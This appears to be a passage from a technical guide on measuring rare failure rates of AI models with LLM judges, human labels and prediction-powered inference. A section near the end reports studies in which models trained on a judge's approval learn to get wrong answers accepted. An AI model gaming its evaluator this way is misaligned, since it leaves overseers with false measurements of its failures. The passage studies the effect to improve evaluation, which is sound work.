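Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling each group up to all its patients gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the recall among all patients is about 57%. The same correction lowers the false-alarm rate from 42% to 9%.

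This scaling, which Begg and Greenes proposed, gives each label the same kind of weight as in the previous section. It works only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If the 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies because they had symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make the true recall higher than 57%. An evaluator avoids this problem by drawing the unflagged outputs at random.

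A few cases can also change the corrected recall a lot. It would be 87% if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a less obvious version, in which patients with positive results get a better reference test than other patients. This makes the screening test look more accurate than it is for both groups. An evaluator could cause the same error by having experts read flagged outputs and less careful reviewers read the others.

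People can still focus on labelling the most informative outputs if they also sample the rest and weight the results correctly. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two judges marked 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the 2,748 agreements. After weighting the two groups by their frequency, the study found that its main judge agreed with the human on 91.4% of responses. Without the weights, the figure would have been about 77%, because disagreements made up half the labelled sample but 8% of all responses.

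A random sample can also become unrepresentative after the evaluator has drawn it. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that crowdworkers often decline to rate highly sensitive content. If the true failure rate is 1%, and reviewers skip half of the failures but only 5% of the other outputs, the failure rate among the completed labels is 0.53%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that when the chance of a missing label depends on the label itself, every method it tested is biased, including using human labels alone. The evaluator should therefore record which outputs reviewers skipped and have someone else label them, or at least a random share.

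### Wrong human labels

PPI estimates the rate at which reviewers mark outputs as failures. If they mark a share s of true failures and a share f of good outputs, that rate is

sθ + f(1−θ).

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, and reviewers miss half of the failures and wrongly mark 0.5% of good outputs as failures, the expected failure rate from their labels is about 0.55%. About nine in ten of the outputs they mark are not failures. More labels from the same reviewers would only narrow the interval around 0.55%.

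High overall agreement could again hide these errors. If two such reviewers made errors independently, they would agree on 99% of outputs, but one would confirm only about 5% of the failures the other marked.

Reviewers often disagree on tasks where both labels are common. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), two graduate-level annotators decided whether to accept answers from two question-answering datasets, and agreed on 85% and 86% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 settled the disagreements, so a language model decided about one reference label in seven. This is risky for PPI because if the judge under test shares that model's mistakes, the comparison with the reference labels will count them as correct, and the correction won't remove them.

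Adjudication, in which an expert settles doubtful labels, helps only with the outputs the expert sees. The table shows the expected rate for the reviewers in the example, assuming their errors are independent and the expert is always right.

| Procedure | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.55% |
| One reviewer, with an expert checking every marked failure | 0.05% |
| Two reviewers, with an expert settling disagreements | 0.078% |
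| Truth | 0.1% |

Checking only the marked failures causes verification bias again, this time from the reviewer instead of the judge. Adding a second reviewer helps, but a quarter of the failures still get past both if the reviewers' misses are independent. The share would probably be higher in practice, because a failure that is hard for one reviewer to notice tends to be hard for the other.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, solve this by applying the PPI correction twice. Reviewers label a random sample of the outputs, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. The first correction uses the expert's labels to remove the reviewers' average error, and the second uses the corrected labels to remove the judge's average error. The expert may look at disagreements more often than agreements, but every kind of case needs a known,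 non-zero chance of adjudication. The method assumes that the expert's labels are right, but it assumes nothing about the reviewers' error rates or whether their errors are independent.

In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, the method kept its stated coverage and had 10–17% less error than using the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels were informative. This is equivalent to having roughly 25–45% more expert labels. Rare failures would be much harder to measure. Suppose two reviewers read 10,000 outputs with a failure rate of 0.1%, and both miss the same two or three of the ten failures. If an expert rechecks 5% of the outputs on which they agree, the chance of finding a missed failure is only about 12%. Each one found would count as 20 failures and raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points.

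Without an expert, the evaluator needs stronger assumptions. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that uses several imperfect labels for each item and no perfect ones, but acknowledges that the sampling design doesn't guarantee the conditions the method needs.

### Whose judgement counts

Labelers can disagree without any of them making an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reviews research arguing that people often disagree about toxicity or hate speech because they understand the text differently. The evaluator then has to decide whose judgement defines a failure and get the labels from those people.

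Suppose one group of users would mark 1% of a model's replies as harassment and another group 3%, and each group is half of the users. The failure rate for the average user is 2%. If 90% of the labels come from the first group, the labelled set gives a rate of 1.2%, and PPI estimates that rate instead of 2%.

Guerdan and colleagues correct for unrepresentative raters with a doubly robust estimate, a type of method that includes PPI as a special case. They train a model to predict each person's rating from the text, the rater's characteristics and a "persona" rating, which a language model gives when told to respond as that kind of person. They average the predictions over the intended raters and outputs, then add the average prediction error on the collected ratings. They weight each error to make up for under-represented raters and for ratings that people didn't complete. In the harassment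 example, the second group's labels would have a weight of 5 and the first group's about 0.56.

With PPI on a random sample, the evaluator knows the weights. In this method, both the predictions and the weights come from models, and the estimate can fail if both are wrong. The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics capture everything that makes the two populations rate differently. In one synthetic and two partly synthetic tests, its intervals kept their coverage under more severe sampling bias than the intervals from PPI++ and a related method, but only up to a point. The method can't correct for a missing group of raters if nobody from that group took part.

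### Tuning the judge on the labels that correct it

An evaluator might try to improve the judge that flags 5.75% of outputs when 1% are failures by adding all 1,000 human-labelled outputs to its prompt as examples. The judge then copies the right answer for each of those outputs, but it may be no better on new ones. Y − J is now zero for every labelled output, so its average and variance on the labelled set are both zero. PPI therefore makes no correction and gives an estimate of 5.75%, with an interval of about ±0.14 points, which is far too narrow.

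Ordinary tuning causes a weaker form of the same bias. The evaluator keeps changes that fix mistakes on the labelled set, and some fixes work only there, so the measured error understates the error on the other outputs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* reports that, in tests on housing data, reusing the training labels for the correction reduced the coverage of 90% intervals to as little as 47%.

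Judges with tuned prompts can also overfit. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used DeepSeek to tune a judge prompt on 540 human-labelled examples, then tested it on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement for graded scores, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. With the same prompt, Kimi's kappa hardly changed, from 0.712 to 0.711. The prompt may have fitted DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the tuning examples, although 108 examples give an imprecise estimate.

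The simplest remedy is to tune the judge on one set of human labels and correct it with another. This uses up labels, so Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a form of cross-fitting that uses every label for both purposes:

1. Divide the labelled set at random into K equal parts, often ten.
2. For each part, train a judge on all the other parts.
3. Have all K judges mark the judged-only set, and average their flag rates.
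4. Calculate Y − J for each labelled output, using the judge whose training left that output out.
5. Add the average of Y − J to the average flag rate.

The estimate is unbiased because the evaluator measures each judge's error only on outputs that judge was not trained on. In experiments on simulated data and satellite images of the Amazon, Zrnic and Candès found that this approach gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting aside some of the labels for training.

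The interval also assumes that the K judges become more alike as the labelled set grows. This is doubtful when failures are rare. If the labelled set contains five failures, leaving out one part of the set may remove the only example of one kind of failure, and the judge trained without it could behave quite differently. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) likewise warns that cross-fitting stops an answer from influencing its own prediction but doesn't by itself make the inference valid.

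Cross-fitting a judge prompt requires an automatic tuning procedure that can start afresh for each part of the labeled data. A person who has read all the labels can't write a prompt uninfluenced by the held-out ones. With ten judges and 100,000 outputs, the evaluator also has to pay for a million verdicts. For most language-model judges, a separate tuning set, perhaps of labeled outputs from an earlier model, is more practical.

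### A new model, judge or set of prompts

A correction is valid only for the model whose outputs the humans labelled, and reusing it for another model can cause large errors when failures are rare. For the judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the correction at a 1% failure rate is −4.75 percentage points. If a second model also fails 1% of the time, the same correction gives an estimated failure rate of 2.0% when the judge's false-alarm rate on that model is 6%, and 0.01% when it is 4%.

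*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) may contain another example of the differences between models that Fiedler found. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, both rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's replies as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro's replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% as safe and GPT-4o rated 18%. The comparison covered only 150 replies in total, so the gap is a dozen replies at most, but it is still a reason not to transfer a correction from one model to the other.

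A new model needs new human labels, and so does a new set of prompts, since the judge may make more mistakes on some topics than on others. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the failure rate changes, but only if the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

Changing the judge takes less work. The human labels for a model's outputs are still correct, so the evaluator only has to run the new judge on both the labelled and the judged-only sets. The evaluator should avoid mixing verdicts from two versions of a judge, which can happen unnoticed if a provider updates the model behind a fixed name or someone edits the judge's prompt between the two runs. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tested judges on identical answers, so that only the examples in the judge's prompt could change the verdicts, and found that the examples biased the verdicts in a consistent direction. Having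 the judge re-mark some of the labelled outputs at the end of the second run is an easy way to detect a change.

### Training a model against its judge

Developers often train models with a judge's verdicts as the reward. This reward penalizes the failures the judge catches but not the ones it misses. Training can therefore lower the judge's recall, as in the earlier harassment example, where fixing most of the failures the judge caught cut its recall from 80% to 29%.

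Training can also turn failures the judge would have caught into failures it misses, without making the model better. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. At the start of training, the strongest judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16% of one model's wrong answers and 22% of the other's. Late in training, it accepted 47% and 54%. Weaker judges' acceptance rates for wrong answers rose from 27–56% to 76–99%. One typical solution was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

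In Wang's figures for one pair of model and judge, a correction measured before training would be too small afterwards. Before training, the judge rejected 43% of the model's answers to new problems and 67% were wrong, so the correction would be +24 percentage points. After training, the judge rejected only 9% although 75% were wrong, so the model would need a correction of +66 points. Adding the earlier correction to the later rejection rate gives an estimated failure rate of 33%, less than half the true rate.

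When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger model's accuracy on new problems rose by about five points. The smaller model showed no clear improvement, so the judges didn't necessarily cause its lack of progress when it was trained on their approval. These are small models, and within a family the larger judge was fooled less. The results show how far a judge's recall can fall, but not how far it would fall for the strongest current systems.

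Some of the damage may be confined to the training prompts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7–8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorised each rewarded mistake for a single question. The judge's miss rate would therefore be much higher on training questions than on new ones, and an estimate from either set would be far off for the other.

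Judges' errors about a whole category did carry over to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, when given new questions about such capitals, the model refused to name 98% of those it could name before. These errors were false alarms, and the experiments don't show whether a category of missed failures would spread in the same way. A preference for long answers did spread in all eight runs that tested it. Wang's models may likewise have learned a general way of writing that makes judges more likely to accept an answer, since acceptance rose on new problems too.

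Replacing one judge with several may not help. When Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five judges at the same strictness, the models still refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. Developers can instead estimate the failure rate from a new random sample of the final model's outputs with new human labels, including many outputs that the judge didn't flag. PPI is valid on that sample even if they trained the model against the same judge, though the judge will probably do little to reduce the number of human labels needed.

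### Related prompts and repeated checks

The interval formulas treat each labelled output as an independent draw. Ten replies to the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that causes one failure is likely to cause others. If m replies share each prompt and the correlation between their labels is c, the variance of the human-only estimate is larger by a factor of

1 + (m−1)c.

With 1,000 labels on 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the labels give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. In the worked example with a 5% failure rate, the half-width of the human-only interval would grow from 1.35 to about 2.6 percentage points. The effect on a zero-failure bound can be even larger. Suppose reviewers find no failures in 3,000 replies to 300 random prompts. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the evaluator has tested only 300 independent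 cases, and the 95% upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

The safest design is to label one reply for each randomly chosen prompt. If a prompt has several labeled replies, the evaluator can average Y − J within each prompt and calculate the variance of those averages across prompts, or resample whole prompts, as Wang does for some of his intervals. The same applies when the sample includes many messages from one user or many steps from one agent session.

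An evaluator also has to decide on the analysis before seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, using new labels and a 95% bound each time. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. Trying several judges, definitions of failure or correction methods on one labelled set and reporting the lowest bound is a similar mistake. It is also a mistake to stop labelling as soon as the bound falls below the limit, unless the method allows it, as e-values do.

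One remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among all the planned tests. With ten tests, each gets 0.5%, and showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 5,300 labels without a failure instead of 2,995. Before anyone labels the first output, the evaluator should also write down the definition of a failure, the judge and its prompt, the sampling plan, the estimator and the stopping rule.
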